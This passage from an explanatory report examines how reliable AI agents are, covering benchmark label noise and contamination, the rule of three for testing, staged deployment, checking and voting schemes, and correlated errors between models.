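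Larger models were less affected by length alone, and the biggest that Sinha and colleagues tested without extended reasoning were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers in the history were correct. But mistakes in the history still made these models less accurate. The researchers suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text may also continue a pattern of errors. Telling models to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem, but removing earlier turns from the history reduced it. Models that reason before answering were unaffected, and most current agents use such models, so this cause of failure may matter less for them.

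Errors can accumulate in longer tasks even when no step is of a new kind. In one test in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), agents had to follow a hidden chain of links, inspecting each one to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B always succeeded on chains of two and four links, but only 13 percent of the time on chains of sixteen. Across the study, 21 percent of runs included a reply that the test program couldn't read as a valid action. Most of the models were small or old, and the tasks were artificial. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) reports moderate support for a constant rate of irrecoverable mistakes on recent mathematical programming puzzles.

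An advocate of the novelty explanation could reply that a task's length can itself be unfamiliar. If a model was trained mostly on short jobs, a history of 100 turns is a new situation even though each turn is routine. An analyst could then classify the same failure as ordinary by looking at the step where it happened, or as novel by looking at the whole task.

### Random and systematic errors

Asking a model the same question many times can show whether its errors are random or consistent. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this approach in research for Anthropic's fellowship programme. They wanted to know whether more capable models would fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They generally took at least 30 answers to each question and split the error into two parts:

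error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, so it measures consistent mistakes. Variance measures how much the answers scatter around their average. The researchers use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of total error that comes from variance.

If an agent scores 1 for passing a task and 0 for failing, and passes with probability p, its average squared error is 1 − p, of which (1 − p)² comes from bias and p(1 − p) from variance. The two invoice agents described earlier each succeed 90 percent of the time. The agent that fails at random has an error of 0.10, with 0.01 from bias and 0.09 from variance, so its incoherence is 90 percent. The agent that always fails on foreign-currency invoices has no variance, so its incoherence is zero.

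Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and other tasks. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Because this could have been due to harder questions taking longer, the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but had more random errors.

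As models in the Qwen3 family grew, the share of error due to variance fell on easy questions. On the hardest questions it tended to rise, though that trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors overall on both, but on hard questions, size reduced consistent mistakes faster than random ones.

Random errors are not the same as ordinary errors, though. A model can make either kind of mistake on either kind of task.

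| | Familiar task | Novel task |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | Occasionally miscopies a figure | Guesses differently each time at a rule it has never seen |
| Systematic error | Names the first of two events when asked for the second | Charges every passenger a fee that the airline has suspended |

Vendrow and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Small made the mistake about the order of events on more than 85 percent of questions with that format. They also found that an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up numbers that were already whole. When it calculated that a school trip needed exactly 737 buses, it answered 738 on the grounds that nobody can hire part of a bus. It made this mistake about 20 percent of the time when the correct answer was a prime number, and less often otherwise.

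Sorting events by date and dividing students between buses are both familiar tasks. These cases show that an agent can fail repeatedly on one narrow kind of question even when that kind is familiar, so an operator who sees a cluster of failures can't assume that novelty caused it.

### Failures that cluster on particular tasks

METR's repeated runs contain many such clusters. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 percent of the sets of attempts at one task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 percent expected if attempts were independent and success depended only on task length.

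The expected figure of 60 percent is already high because most sets involve tasks well above or below an agent's limit. An agent with an even chance of success would get eight identical results less than 1 percent of the time, while one with a 99 percent chance would do so 92 percent of the time. The gap between 60 and 83 percent means that something besides length makes particular tasks reliably easy or impossible for an agent.

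An agent may fail a task because the task is novel, but also because it is difficult, since even a familiar kind of task may depend on an insight that the agent never has. In METR's first set of tasks, when one model did worse on a task than the task's length predicted, other models tended to do worse on it too, with an average correlation of 0.40. Some tasks are evidently hard for models in general. This could be because the tasks are difficult or because several developers' training data have the same gap.

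Nguyen and Fithian's own model allows for these clusters by letting a system have a particular strength or weakness that its general ability doesn't capture, but it doesn't explain where that strength or weakness comes from.

Label noise can also produce unanimous failures, because if a scoring program rejects a correct solution, even a perfect agent will fail every time. The 83 percent also includes sets in which every attempt passed, so some of the excess comes from tasks that are unexpectedly easy for agents.

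Thomas Kwa writes in a note for METR that its developers, like most, mainly create tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. Such a set contains more tasks beyond an agent's ability than a typical office would give it. METR's data is therefore a poor guide to how failures would divide between ordinary errors and novel situations in an operator's own work.

### Messy tasks

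Agents do worse on messy tasks, and they are less likely to have practised many of the complications that make a task messy. METR scored its original longer tasks for messiness, giving one point for each of 16 properties, including novel situations, limited resources and the need to coordinate in real time. Each extra point went with a success rate about 8 percent lower than the task's length predicted.

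This is weak evidence about novelty, because the score combines it with 15 other properties. An agent might fail because a task was new or because it had to react quickly to events. The score also left about three-quarters of the variation in results unexplained.

METR found that AI agents' success on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points between 2023 and 2025 in both the messier and the tidier half of the tasks. If novelty set a fixed limit on success, progress on the messier half should have been slower. But the tasks averaged only about 3 out of 16 for messiness, and none scored above 8, so a limit that appears only in very messy work would not have shown up. A limit near 99 percent would not have shown up either, because the agents were still failing too often to reach it.

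### Failures in a working system

Records from systems in daily use could show more than tests can if they included how familiar each situation was. But studies of agent failures often sort them by what went wrong. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses ten categories, such as missing information, stopping too early and choosing an action that contradicts the agent's own reasoning. *UniACE* (2026) uses six, including invalid tool calls and running out of time. Neither list has a category for novelty, so stopping too early would get the same label whether it happened on a routine refund or in the week of the ash cloud.

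*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives a more detailed account of failures in one working system. Wu, an independent researcher, runs a personal assistant that carries out about 40 scheduled jobs using models from eight providers. Over eight weeks, Wu investigated 22 incidents in which something failed but every automatic check still passed.

| Cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Skipped deployment steps, or faulty diagnostic tools | 8 |
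| Software hid an error or removed the information about its cause | 5 |
| Code relied on a false assumption about its surroundings or inputs | 4 |
| A language model turned corrupted input into false statements | 4 |
| An unexpected quirk of the operating system or another platform | 1 |

In one incident, a logging fault saved a web server's error message in place of industry news. A language model then wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, and the system sent it to the user as a routine summary.

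It is hard to say whether this was an ordinary error. Error messages are common in the text that models learn from, but in this job, one had never before appeared in place of the news. For each incident, Wu asked which individually harmless conditions had occurred together for the first time. Many failures in complex software may come from such new combinations of familiar conditions.

Wu also looked back at 15 of the incidents and judged that the system's automatic rules would have prevented none of them, although updated rules would stop 87 percent from happening again. Wu included only incidents that the automatic checks had missed, so a prevention rate near zero was almost guaranteed and is weak evidence that each new failure was unlike the previous ones. The study also left out failures that were obvious at once, such as crashes, which may have been more routine. It covered only one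 system, and no independent person confirmed the categories, so the counts can't show how failures divide in other systems.

### What counts as novel

Separating failures caused by novel situations from ordinary errors requires a way to recognise a novel task, and developers often don't disclose enough about a model's training data for an outsider to do so. A task that looks strange to its operator may have appeared many times in training. Analysts can also reason in a circle by calling a task novel only after an agent fails on it, which would attribute every failure to novelty.

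Tests probably understate the share of failures that novelty causes. Kwa points out that developers train models extensively on tasks that a program can score, and that any such task can become training material. Most of the agent tests described here use similar tasks. These tests measure failure rates on ordinary work well, but they provide little information about how often novel situations arise or how agents handle them. The evidence for ordinary errors is stronger partly because such errors are easier to test for.

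An operator that can't see a model's training data can instead define a task as novel if the operator's own tests include nothing like it. Someone still has to decide which tasks are alike, and small differences can matter, as the drop in accuracy on reworded requests shows. But the operator can check its own tests, and this definition helps it judge how far a measured success rate applies.

Under this definition, the share of novel tasks changes over time. After the week of the ash cloud, the airline could add cancellations under suspended fare rules to its tests, and those cancellations would no longer be novel. A new booking system or a change in the law would create new gaps in the tests.

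Counting failures also ignores their cost. Suppose an ordinary failure costs $200 because the staff know how to correct it, while a novel one costs $2,000 because nobody notices it for days. If 5 percent of ordinary tasks fail and 2 percent of tasks are novel, as before, 100 tasks would produce an average of 4.9 ordinary failures costing $980 and one novel failure costing $2,000. Novelty would cause about a sixth of the failures but two-thirds of the losses. These costs are invented, and novel failures could instead be the less expensive kind if the agent tended to stop and ask for help in unfamiliar situations. But an operator who expects them to be ten times as expensive should worry about them well before its agent reaches 98 percent.

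### Experiments that could separate the causes

Researchers could test agents on matched pairs of tasks. In one version, an agent would process refunds under an airline's normal rules. In the other, it would use rules the researchers had invented for the experiment, so they couldn't appear in any training data. The instructions would state both sets of rules equally clearly, and both versions would need the same number of steps. People new to the work should take about as long and make about as many mistakes on each version. Without that check, more failures under the invented rules might only mean that those rules were harder.

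Each agent would attempt both versions many times, and the combination of results would point to a cause.

| Normal rules | Invented rules | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Fails on some attempts | Fails about as often | Random error |
| Fails every time | Fails every time | Difficulty, a blind spot or a faulty answer key |
| Succeeds every time | Fails on some or all attempts | Novelty |

When an agent fails every time on both versions, researchers should check the answer key by hand, as Vendrow and colleagues did. They could then give the agent the correct plan and all the facts it needs, as Sinha and colleagues did in their test. If the agent still fails, the error is in how it carries out the plan.

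An experiment like this would measure how novelty affects an agent, but not how often novel situations arise in practice. It would also include only surprises the researchers had thought of. An operator could fill that gap by logging its own work. For each new task, someone who doesn't know the outcome would record whether the existing tests cover it. Comparing the failure rates of covered and uncovered tasks would give all three quantities in the formula. Recording how much harm each failure caused would show which kind does more harm.

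If 2 percent of tasks were novel, and the agent failed on half of those and 0.1 percent of the rest, a log of 10,000 tasks would contain about 100 failures on 200 novel tasks and about 10 on 9,800 ordinary ones. That would be enough to show that novel tasks caused most of the failures, but only enough for a rough estimate of the ordinary failure rate, because 10 failures are consistent with a true rate from about half to nearly twice the observed one.

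## How much testing it takes to show a given level

An operator usually has to decide whether to delegate long before it has a log of 10,000 tasks. Even a trial with no failures doesn't show that the agent's failure rate is zero.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails on a share p of tasks and its failures are independent. The chance that it completes n tasks without failing is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance at 5 percent:

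(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, if an agent completes 300 tasks without failing, its operator can be 95 percent confident that it fails on no more than about 1 task in 100. An agent with a higher failure rate would complete all 300 less than 5 percent of the time. Medical researchers have the same problem when nobody in a trial has a particular side effect. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses the exact version of the formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), where n is the number of patients, to plan small trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule of three as a regulatory requirement in drug safety.

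A single failure makes the required trial more than half as long again.

| Success rate to show | Tasks needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 99.999% | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |

The operator has to choose the length of the trial in advance. If it plans for 300 tasks but extends the trial to 470 after one failure, an agent that fails on 1 task in 100 has about a 7.6 percent chance of passing, instead of the intended 5 percent.

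If the system made no errors, the trial needed to show the required reliability would be about 100 tasks for the tax return discussed earlier, 1,500 for the database change and 3,000 for the prescription. At ten tasks a day, those trials would take ten days, five months and ten months. Showing 99.999 percent reliability at that rate would take 82 years. The same arithmetic applies to finding rare bugs. *Five Nine Problems* describes a bug that affected one input in 65,536, and a tester would have needed about 196,000 random inputs for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

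These are minimum figures, and an agent that only just meets the requirement will probably fail the trial. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5 percent has only a 22 percent chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure. Even at 99.9 percent, the chance is 74 percent. If the true failure rate is just below the limit, the trial has to be much larger. According to *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, showing that a problem's rate is no more than 1.1 percent takes about 30,000 observations when the true rate is 1 percent.

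### Independent and varied tasks

The rule of three assumes that every trial is independent, but an agent's attempts at the same task usually all pass or all fail, as METR's data showed. If they always did, five attempts at each of 60 tasks would count as only 60 trials, and a perfect score would show a failure rate below about 5 percent, not 1 percent. A perfect score on the 26 verified airline tasks in τ-bench would show only that the agent succeeds more than 89 percent of the time.

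The rule also applies separately to each kind of work on which the agent's failure rate might differ. If 30 of 300 invoices are in foreign currency and the agent processes them all correctly, it could still fail on nearly a tenth of foreign-currency invoices.

Thomas Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, which matches the rule of three for an agent that never fails. If each band covered a tenfold range, METR's range of one second to 30 hours would span five bands and need about 1,500 tasks, but METR has only 228. Long tasks are especially laborious to add, because doing 300 eight-hour tasks once each would take a skilled person 2,400 hours.

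### Faulty tasks

Even a large and varied test can't show a 99 percent success rate if too much of its grading is wrong. Let e be the share of tasks on which the grader rejects every answer, and f the agent's true failure rate on the rest. The measured failure rate is then

e + (1 − e)f.

If 2 percent of a test's tasks have wrong answer keys or faulty grading, an agent that truly fails once in 1,000 tasks scores 97.9 percent and one that fails once in 100 scores 97.0 percent. The scores differ by only 0.9 points, even though the second agent fails ten times as often. Neither agent can reach 99 percent on this test, so Kwa wants the share of such tasks, called label noise, to be far below 1 percent.

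Two widely used coding tests fall far short of that. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real problems in open-source software. An agent sees the code and a description of the problem, writes a fix, and passes if the fix satisfies hidden tests. When OpenAI assembled the collection in 2024, three software experts checked each of 1,699 candidate tasks and removed the faulty ones.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) re-examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in about 82 of the tasks (59.4 percent). Most of the faulty tasks had tests that could be passed only by writing the fix in one particular way. One test checked for a function called "get_annotation", which the task description didn't mention, so a correct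 fix that used another name would fail.

Those 82 tasks are 16 percent of the collection. The research group Epoch AI had estimated that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks were flawed, which would still be far too many for measuring 99 percent reliability. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9 percent, or about 95 failures, so faulty tasks could have caused most of the failures.

But GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one case, the hidden tests required a setting that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks, so those tasks were evidently in the training data. Faulty tests lower a model's score and memorised answers raise it, so nobody can work out the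 true success rate from the score alone.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated review with a final human judgement found 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers found 249. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports a separate check of the whole set that judged 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable.

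Some of the broken tasks must have raised scores. The best models passed 80.3 percent of the 731 tasks and failed 144. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, the other 56 of the 200 broken tasks counted as passes. One reason is that some tests check too little, so incomplete fixes pass. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4 percent of all the tasks. Another reason is copying. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied fixes from a project's history of changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

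An operator with its own test can correct some of these errors easily. If an agent fails 3 tasks out of 300, someone can check those three by hand and throw out any that were unfair. Finding bad work that the grader accepted is much harder, because any of the 297 passes could be wrong.

### Passing a test and doing usable work

Work can pass a sound test and still be unusable. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of software projects used in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 fixes written by AI models, nearly all of which had passed the automated tests. They decided whether they would accept each fix into the project, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

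Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted 68 percent of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model with 34 percent of its fixes accepted would score 50 percent.

After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower on average than on the automated tests. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. Some of these fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which a maintainer could tidy up. Others broke different parts of the software or didn't solve the problem at all. Fixes in this second group would be failures in a delegated task, but they counted as successes in the automated score.

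The models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and revise the work. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems, and current models may do better, since the newest one it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. Even so, an agent that passes 300 automated tests in a row has shown only that it passes such tests 99 percent of the time, not that it does acceptable work 99 percent of the time.

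METR's results seem to conflict with OpenAI's audit in one respect, but the two counted different things. OpenAI counted tests that could reject a correct fix, while METR counted cases where tests had rejected one. METR's maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected valid work. METR's sample is also small and came from three of the benchmark's twelve projects.

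The 68 percent figure is a problem for showing high reliability in work that people judge by taste as well as correctness. If reviewers reject a third of the work that a project once accepted, no agent could reach 99 percent by their standard. The operator would need a narrower definition of failure that reviewers can agree on, such as a change that breaks something customers use.

### Why testing alone can't show very low failure rates

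Software engineers debated this question decades before AI agents existed. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test a flight system that may fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. One copy failing at that rate would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Ten thousand copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, which is too few for a good estimate.

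Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't avoid the need for very long testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate per input had fallen from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent as its developers removed bugs. On that trend, the program would reach the required failure rate after 23 bugs were removed, but the last of them would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. The bugs that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. In one military-style command system they examined, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.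 A fix can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires another long run of the program.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes a similar tension in IEC 61508, the standard for industrial safety systems. The standard strongly recommends statistical testing at its highest safety level, but acknowledges that testing can hardly demonstrate the low failure rates that level requires.

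Most delegated office work can tolerate far more than one failure in a billion. Butler and Finelli also allow an exception for systems that get few inputs in use but can be run much faster in testing, because testers can gather years of experience in a short time. This suits AI agents, since an agent that would do ten jobs a day can attempt thousands in parallel. Showing 99.9 percent reliability takes 3,000 runs, and if each takes an hour, 100 copies could finish in 30 hours.

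Computing time is therefore rarely the obstacle at two or three nines. Butler and Finelli warn that someone must also decide whether each answer is right, which can take longer than producing it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier paper and observed that cheap computers had made very long tests feasible, and that the main doubts were now about whether the test set-up and the method of judging answers could be trusted. The faults in the SWE-bench tests raise doubts of this kind.

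Some engineers object to putting probabilities on design faults because they think it wastes resources and encourages self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that these engineers still recommend some practices over others, and that the only way to tell which are better is to ask which lead to fewer accidents. They also deny setting a universal limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available about it.

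### Evidence from design

When testing can't show that a system is reliable enough, engineers look at how its makers designed it. The makers' good record with the same methods helps, but less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini show that if all n systems built with a method have succeeded, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, that is about 92 percent.

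The formula assumes that the next system is similar to the earlier ones. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs, and a newly trained language model may differ from its predecessor in ways that even its developer can't list. Mathematical proof doesn't solve this problem either, because a proof shows that a program matches a formal description, and nobody has a formal description of handling a customer's complaint well.

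Design evidence is much more useful for the ordinary software around the model. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety-critical functions in separate, simple parts, and Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* argues that engineers should design systems from the start to allow rigorous analysis. For example, a short program could block any refund above $200 that the agent requests. Engineers can check that program thoroughly, and it doesn't change when the operator switches to a new model. The program limits how much a failure can cost, though it doesn't make the agent fail less often.

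### Operating history

A long record of real use is the most direct evidence of reliability. The Bell telephone network in the United States reportedly kept its switches to at most three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, so even that record couldn't rule out a rare fault.

AI models are seldom in use long enough to build up such a record. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If a firm gives an agent ten tasks a day and changes models every four months, each model completes about 1,200 tasks. With no failures, that shows a success rate of 99.75 percent, too low for the database change. The firm can't simply add the new model's tasks to the old total, because the old model's record is out of date after the switch.

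Firms that use the same model could pool their records. A thousand firms each doing ten tasks a day would complete 300,000 tasks in a month. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that software can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another because they use it differently. A pooled record would mostly help firms whose work resembles the average, and only if every firm in the pool noticed and reported its failures.

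The work also changes. A spring without failures doesn't show that an agent can handle a tax rule that takes effect in the autumn. Pan and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for such changes, but monitoring is slow to detect them when failures are rare. If an agent's success rate drops from 99.99 to 99.9 percent, an operator with ten tasks a day will wait an average of 100 days for the next failure, and a single failure is only weak evidence that the rate has dropped.

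### Staged release

An operator can also start small and expand as evidence accumulates, as Utah does by having a practitioner authorise every renewal in the first phase of its prescription trial. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a way to decide how fast to expand. For someone who starts with no knowledge of a system, the chance of at least one failure in the next m tasks, after n tasks without any, is about

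m / (n + m).

After 1,000 tasks without a failure, there is a 9 percent chance of at least one failure in the next 100 tasks and a 50 percent chance of at least one in the next 1,000. An operator that can't accept a 9 percent chance should therefore give the system fewer than 100 more tasks before checking the results again.

Staged release suits AI better than design evidence or a long operating history, because it doesn't depend on the new model resembling the old one. But the stages have to start again with each new model, which limits the level of reliability a small operator can show. At ten tasks a day, a stage of 300 tasks takes a month and a stage of 3,000 takes ten months, by which time the operator may have replaced the model twice. The operator could keep the old model longer, if the developer still offers it, but would then go without the improvements in the new one.

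In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini suggested setting looser requirements for some systems early in their service. They wanted an open debate about whether the added risk was acceptable, instead of overstating the technical evidence. For an AI model that never gets past its early service, the looser requirement would in effect be permanent.

Saved tasks can shorten the testing of a new model. If the operator keeps the inputs and checked results of 3,000 past jobs, the new model can attempt them in a day or two, before it handles any live work. The operator has to keep adding recent jobs, because old ones gradually stop resembling current work. It also has to keep the collection private, or later models may learn the answers in training, as they did with SWE-bench Verified.

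## How checking, repetition and reversibility change the level required

An operator can build a system that is more reliable than the model inside it by checking the agent's work, repeating it or making its effects reversible. The harm depends on which mistakes go uncaught and how much damage they do, so an operator that can't show its agent succeeds 99.9 percent of the time may not need that success rate.

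### What a check is worth

Let d be the catch rate, which is the share of failures that a check detects before they do harm. If an agent succeeds with probability p, the share of tasks that end in a harmful failure is

(1 − p)(1 − d).

An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time fails on 10 tasks in 100. A check that catches 90 percent of failures finds nine of those, so harmful failures fall to 1 percent of tasks. The checked agent does no more harm than an unchecked one that succeeds 99 percent of the time, but it gets less done, because someone has to redo or abandon the nine tasks.

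Checking also costs money. Let c be the cost of checking one task, and assume that a caught failure neither earns nor loses anything. With B and L as the gain and loss from the break-even formula, checked delegation pays when

p > ((1 − d)L + c) / (B + (1 − d)L).

If a success earns $100 (B) and an uncaught failure costs $10,000 (L), the required success rate without a check is 99 percent. A $20 check that catches 90 percent of failures lowers it to 92.7 percent. If the check costs $100 instead, the required rate is 100 percent, because the check costs as much as a success earns.

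The table shows the catch rate that four of the tasks priced earlier need to break even, assuming the check costs nothing.

| Task | Agent succeeds 80% of the time | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer refund | 60% | 10% | No check needed |
| Tax filing | 88% | 73% | No check needed |
| Change to a live database | 99.2% | 98.2% | 80% |
| Prescription | 99.6% | 99.1% | 90% |

Checking helps most when the agent is already good. If an agent succeeded on only 80 percent of prescriptions, about the rate the newest agents reached on τ-bench, the check would have to be about as reliable as the agent would need to be without it.

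When a person would otherwise do the task, the check must also cost less than that person's work. If doing the task costs W and someone redoes every failure that the check catches, the agent saves money only when

c < W × (1 − (1 − p)d).

If an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time and a check catches 90 percent of its failures, delegating saves time only when the check takes less than 91 percent as long as doing the work. For an agent that succeeds half the time, the limit is 55 percent. Suppose an accountant takes two hours to prepare a tax return. Checking an agent's arithmetic might take ten minutes, but to find out whether it left out any income, the accountant has to go through the same bank statements again. That takes nearly as long as preparing the return, so delegating the return saves almost no time. Other work is much easier to check than to do. A programmer might need hours to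 find out why an application crashes, but only minutes to run the repaired version.

### A million steps without an error

An operator can also run an agent several times and compare the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg when needed. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). In earlier research, leading models that had to produce the whole solution usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero with more.

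MAKER calls a model separately for each move. The prompt contains a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The program keeps asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other answer. If the model is right with probability p and all its wrong answers are the same, which is the worst case, the vote picks the right answer with probability

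pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The chance of completing the whole puzzle is the chance of getting each step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong needs only a small lead in votes at each step.

| Required lead (k) | Chance of an error-free solution with 20 disks |
|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | Practically zero |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

Requiring the winning answer to lead by one more vote divides this model's error rate per step by about 1,000, so it can handle a task 1,000 times longer. A model that gets one move in ten wrong would need a lead of eight votes for a 95 percent chance of solving the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without extended reasoning, with a lead of three votes, and it made every move correctly.

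The method needs a task that someone can split into small steps. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out, and they accept that an ordinary program could solve the puzzle. Small steps also make voting affordable. By their cost formula, if a model is right on 99 percent of steps, voting on blocks of 1,000 steps would cost more than 10,000 times as much as voting on single steps, because the model would hardly ever get a whole block right.

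Voting also needs a right answer that the program can recognise. MAKER counts votes for identical answers, which works for a puzzle move. Two good replies to a customer's complaint would probably use different words, so each would get one vote. The MAKER paper suggests using a model to decide which answers mean the same thing, but that model could also make mistakes.

Finally, the errors have to differ between attempts. Of the invoice agents described earlier, the one that fails at random on a tenth of its invoices would reach 99.9 percent accuracy with a lead of three votes, while the one that always fails on foreign currency would stay at 90 percent however often it voted. Even very rare errors of this kind would matter in a long task. If the model's most likely answer were wrong on one step in a million, MAKER would solve the 20-disk puzzle only about a third of the time, however large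 the required lead.

Meyerson and colleagues found some steps where errors coincided. One step took 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason. They reduced the problem by discarding answers that were unusually long or badly formatted, since both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. When they repaired badly formatted answers instead, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than chance would explain.

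### When models make the same mistakes

Different models often make the same errors, so using several of them instead of running one repeatedly may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random choice among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

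Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 decide which of two responses was better. Each was right on 91 to 93 percent of the 400 pairs in one test, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The researchers estimate how many independent judges n correlated ones are worth with the formula

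n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation. By this measure, the three judges provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

If the three judges' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been wrong about 1.8 percent of the time. It was actually wrong 6.7 percent of the time, only slightly less than the 8 percent for a single judge. On another set of 300 pairs, the majority was right 68 percent of the time, less than the judges' individual average of 71 percent.

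The correlation also affects the catch rate when one model checks another. If two models each make errors 8 percent of the time with a correlation of 0.56, the second is wrong on about 60 percent of the cases the first gets wrong. It would therefore catch only about 40 percent of the first model's errors, although its general accuracy would suggest 92 percent. An operator has to measure the catch rate on the agent's actual failures.

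A simple model, similar to one in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026), shows how shared failures limit voting. Suppose each attempt fails 10 percent of the time, all attempts fail together on a fixed share of tasks, and the remaining failures are independent.

| Votes | All failures independent | Every attempt fails on 2% of tasks | Every attempt fails on 5% of tasks |
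|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 0.09% | 2.0% | 5.0% |

If failures are independent, taking the majority of nine votes cuts the failure rate by a factor of more than 100. If a fifth of the failures are shared, it cuts the rate only by a factor of five, and adding more votes barely helps. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) proves that, in general, majority voting cannot reduce the error rate below the rate of shared failures.

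Models sometimes make the same error because they share a habit. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models all gave the energy of a reaction as 1,900 kilojoules per mole when the expected answer was the energy per gram. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that when eight candidate answers to a medical question all agreed, they were wrong 13 to 22 percent of the time on three standard tests. An operator who treated unanimous agreement as proof would accept all of these wrong answers.

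Reasoning before answering has mixed effects on voting among a model's repeated answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same Qwen3 models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on, so a vote was less likely to expose them. But the models were wrong less often, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

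Voting can still work well when models have different weaknesses. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) reports a small test in which models listed hazard codes for seven chemicals, and voting corrected 36 of 37 failures by single models. The failures came from only a few of the chemicals, so it may be luck that the models didn't fail on the same ones. Models from different families don't necessarily have different weaknesses, either. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a checker from another model family shared no fewer errors than one from the same family.

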